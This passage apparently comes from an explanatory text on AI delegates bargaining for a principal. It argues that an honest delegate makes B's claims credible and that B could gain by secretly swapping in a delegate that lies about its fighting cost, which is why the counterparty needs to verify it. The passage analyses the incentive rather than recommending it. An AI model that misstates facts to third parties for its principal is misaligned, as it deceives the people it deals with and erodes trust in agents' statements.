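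Some duties to the other side also benefit the principal. Suppose everyone knows that B's delegate never lies to third parties, though it may stay silent. Its statements are then as credible as the unforgeable records that revealed B's cost of fighting, and they raise each side's average payoff by as much as the records did. B therefore has a selfish reason to choose an honest delegate at deployment.

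B's reason to use an honest delegate can disappear once the dispute begins. If B's cost turns out to be 40, B keeps only 10 with the honest delegate, but would get an even split by secretly replacing it with one that claims a cost of 5. A therefore needs to know that it is still dealing with an honest delegate.
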